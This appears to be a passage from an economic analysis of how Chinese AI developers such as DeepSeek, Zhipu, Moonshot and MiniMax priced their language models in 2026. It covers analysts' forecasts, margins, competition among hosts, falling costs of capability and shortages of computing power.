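Morgan Stanley's analysts argued in a note of 9 August, summarised by Wallstreetcn, that competition was moving from price to capability. They reasoned that cutting prices gives a weaker company no lasting protection, because a leading developer can easily release a smaller, cheaper model, while a middling developer cannot easily build a leading one. In their view, a company with a strong model can charge more and spend the revenue on training a stronger one. They expected each new generation of Chinese models to cost more than the last.

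Prices did not follow that forecast in the autumn. Zhipu and Xiaomi launched their next models at the old prices, and Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro below K3. Morgan Stanley had expected MiniMax to demonstrate its pricing power in September or October with M3 Pro, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. In October MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, which it advertised as costing a third as much as M3. Four months is a short time to judge a forecast about generations of models, but Chinese developers now replace their models quickly.

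JPMorgan made a related argument in June, when it read MiniMax's price cut as a sign of weakness because demand for AI exceeded the available computing power. It trusted prices more than test scores, 卜 reports, because developers can tune a model to do well on a test, whereas a price is public and set by the company that knows its customers best. The bank expected prices to fall fastest for routine writing, low-risk coding help and simple use of software tools. It thought the best models could keep their high prices for complex work where mistakes are expensive.

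That division fits what happened in the autumn better than a general end to price cuts does. Zhipu kept its flagship's price and sold GLM-5.3-Flash for a tenth as much. JPMorgan's view of price cuts as a sign of weakness fits less well, because a company whose costs have fallen can charge less without being weak. DeepSeek cut prices in September although it had been short of computing power all year. V4.1-Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the second week of October. In the week to 26 November, two versions of it processed 91 trillion, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表* (2026).

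Some people inside Chinese AI companies also no longer wanted to compete on low prices. In June, AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* asked insiders whether higher prices would drive customers away. One compared the shift to no longer selling erguotou, a cheap liquor, and moving to Moutai, an expensive one. The insider said that losing some customers was acceptable because margins would be much higher.

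TMTPost's article of 2 November, *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始* (2026), also declares the price war over, but it says a "cost war" has just begun, in which developers use better engineering to reduce what customers actually spend. The difference matters to developers because they cannot fund price cuts out of profit for long, but they can sustain cuts that come from lower running costs. Customers may not care why their tasks become cheaper.

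### How Chinese developers choose a price

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an English adaptation of Zhu Yingli's article for the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes two pricing methods. One is cost-based pricing, in which a company adds its desired profit to the cost of serving a million tokens. That cost includes computing, networking, storage and maintenance, but not research or salaries. DeepSeek and Xiaomi lean towards this method.

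When setting prices, most other developers first compare their model's ability and price with those of its rivals and decide which price band it belongs in. Their sales and infrastructure teams usually also measure running costs under realistic loads before a release, but these costs are a secondary consideration.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business should earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. He saw no need to raise prices to the level that would maximize revenue or profit. At that rate, equipment that lasts five years brings in six times what it cost, which is a gross margin of 83.3% if there are no other costs. The actual margin in the first seven months of 2026 was 82.9%, according to a report by The Information that Zhou cites.

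The first seven months ended before the August increase, so DeepSeek was already earning about what Liang wanted from its API at the old prices. The figure also contradicts Lv's claim that DeepSeek lost more money the more customers used its models, unless those losses include research spending.

For a customer with a steady load, the August prices were about two and a half times the old ones. If costs and traffic had stayed the same, DeepSeek's gross margin would have risen to about 93%, and it would have recovered the cost of the equipment in about four months. Liang's rule cannot justify such an increase, but the shortage of computing power can. This fits LatePost's account, in which DeepSeek also adjusts its prices to keep its machines busy without overloading them.

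The September cut follows the rule more closely. V4.1-Flash needed less memory for its cache, and DeepSeek lowered its prices. A company that prices this way may cut repeatedly without responding to competitors, so its cuts alone do not amount to a price war. They still put pressure on developers that set their prices relative to competitors', because DeepSeek's price is one of those they compare against.

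Moonshot had much less room to cut the price of Kimi K3. Openzeka, a distributor of Nvidia hardware, tested the model on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which processed about 4 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens an hour. At a rental price of $8.99 an hour for each chip, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost nearly $18. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens at launch. It surely pays less than retail rent for its chips, but it could hardly have matched DeepSeek's prices with Kimi K3.

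### Did rivals stop answering one another's cuts?

The increase mostly ended the price war. Over about three weeks from late May to mid-June, Xiaomi, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance all cut prices or offered discounts. Tencent also cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%, Zhou reports. DeepSeek had lowered V4-Pro's cached-input price by the same percentage in April. From August to early December, MiniMax's pricing of M3.1 Flash was the only known move by a Chinese developer that looks like a response to a rival's cut.

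The timing suggests that DeepSeek's increase was not what stopped the price war. There is no known exchange of cuts between the middle of June and 13 August either, and Moonshot had launched K3 at a much higher price in July. TMTPost had already reported in June that some developers were raising prices to cover the cost of computing while others were cutting them to attract developers. DeepSeek's move towards the first group may have helped to discourage further cuts, but its own cut in September soon put pressure on its competitors again.

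Counting cuts in list prices also misses some of the competition. Industry representatives said that the time between model updates had shrunk from about three months to between four and six weeks, according to TechNode. A developer that expects to replace its model next month has little reason to cut the price of the current one, because it can release the new model at a lower price, as MiniMax did in October.

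Other hosts also keep pressure on prices. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August and sold the model at half price. A day later, 12 other companies were selling it on OpenRouter, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, according to an Epoch AI study summarised by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Use of the model grew by 17% over the same period, so customers were switching sellers rather than abandoning the model.

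Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also estimated that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Even if every Chinese developer agreed to stop cutting prices, other companies could still host any model whose licence allows it and charge less than the developer does.

### The same work kept getting cheaper

The broadest measure for the third test comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold fall in a year.

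One example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, reaching that score cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors reach it too. Moonshot's prices fit this pattern, since K3 was expensive in July and its successor was about a third cheaper in October.

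Other estimates vary widely. CatalystNeuro's blog post of 19 August, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, uses costs measured by Artificial Analysis to estimate that the price of a given level of ability fell about 30-fold in a year. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The fall depends heavily on the task, so a company's own bill may not shrink 13-fold.

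Nils Lehr, who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss. DeepSeek's 82.9% margin is good evidence that it wasn't selling its own models at a loss, excluding research costs. Zhipu's gross margin on its API business was much lower, at 24.6% in the first half of 2026. If Zhipu had cut all its API prices by a quarter with the same costs and traffic, it would have lost money on that business even before research costs.

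Epoch AI's estimate covers several years and models from any country, so it cannot show whether the decline in Chinese prices paused in August. The decline probably did pause for customers who bought directly from developers. Even those who switched from V4-Flash to Luna, the cheapest model known to match its score, paid 5 cents a task instead of 3. Customers could avoid this increase by buying V4-Flash from a cheap host.

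In September, DeepSeek's own prices began falling again. For a customer with a steady load, the example job costs about 6.3 yuan on V4.1-Flash, compared with 9.2 yuan on V4-Pro in early August. That is 32% less for a model that DeepSeek ranks higher, assuming both use the same number of tokens. For 9.2 yuan, the customer could instead use Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored higher than V4.1-Flash on Artificial Analysis's index.

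Customers moving from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash pay more, but very cheap models are still available for simple work. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash costs 0.8 yuan per million output tokens for short texts, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek给免费对话标了价，谁先赚到钱* (2026). That is a tenth of V4.1-Flash's peak price and less than half of V4-Flash's price before August. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 268 yuan. One person quoted in the article said general-purpose models were getting cheaper and high-value ones more expensive.

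In September, after the year's price increases, the research firm Rhodium Group compared what models cost to complete a standard task. Most leading Chinese models cost between 4 and 50 cents, while the most capable Claude models cost $2 to $4, according to 虎嗅's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵* (2026). The price of a Chinese model therefore still depends far more on which one the customer chooses than on DeepSeek's August increase.

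### Computing power limits further cuts

A developer running at full capacity gains little from cutting its price, because it cannot serve the customers the lower price attracts. Demand in China has been growing fast. Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and more than 500 trillion by June, according to a later TechNode report. The two figures may not count the same things, but even a much smaller rise would be hard to meet with new chips.

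China's investment in AI computing is growing more slowly than that, and from a lower base than America's. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese investment will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and estimates China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

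Developers can also ration a low price instead of raising it, so that not every customer can get it. Alibaba offered programmers a subscription of about 200 yuan a month for up to 90,000 requests, but released it in daily batches that sold out within minutes, The Wire China reported. In mid-November, DeepSeek limited free users of its app to about 40,000 characters of input at a time and introduced a usage allowance.

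A US rule that took effect on 19 November could make computing scarcer. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing them. A developer that loses this capacity may have to move training onto chips that now serve customers.

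The rule came too late to explain the August increase, and it has not yet had a visible effect on prices. On 28 November DeepSeek still listed V4.1-Flash at its September prices and V4-Pro at its August ones, and on 2 December Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 at its predecessor's price. Zhipu may be more exposed to the rule than most, because Morgan Stanley said a lack of computing power abroad was limiting its growth. An American host that runs an open-weight Chinese model for its own customers does not supply computing power to a Chinese company, so price cuts could continue outside China even if developers there run short.

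DeepSeek's shortage is also partly its own choice. Epoch AI estimates that the company uses more than 70% of its computing power for training. Reducing that share to 50% would give it at least two thirds more capacity for customers but would slow work on its next models.

More efficient models and machines can also ease the limit. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running a model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. V4.1-Flash's smaller cache, for example, helped DeepSeek serve more users at lower cost and charge them less. A price cut meant only to win customers is harder to sustain. By Liang's measure, DeepSeek could afford its spring prices, but it lacked the machines to serve everyone who wanted to buy at those prices.
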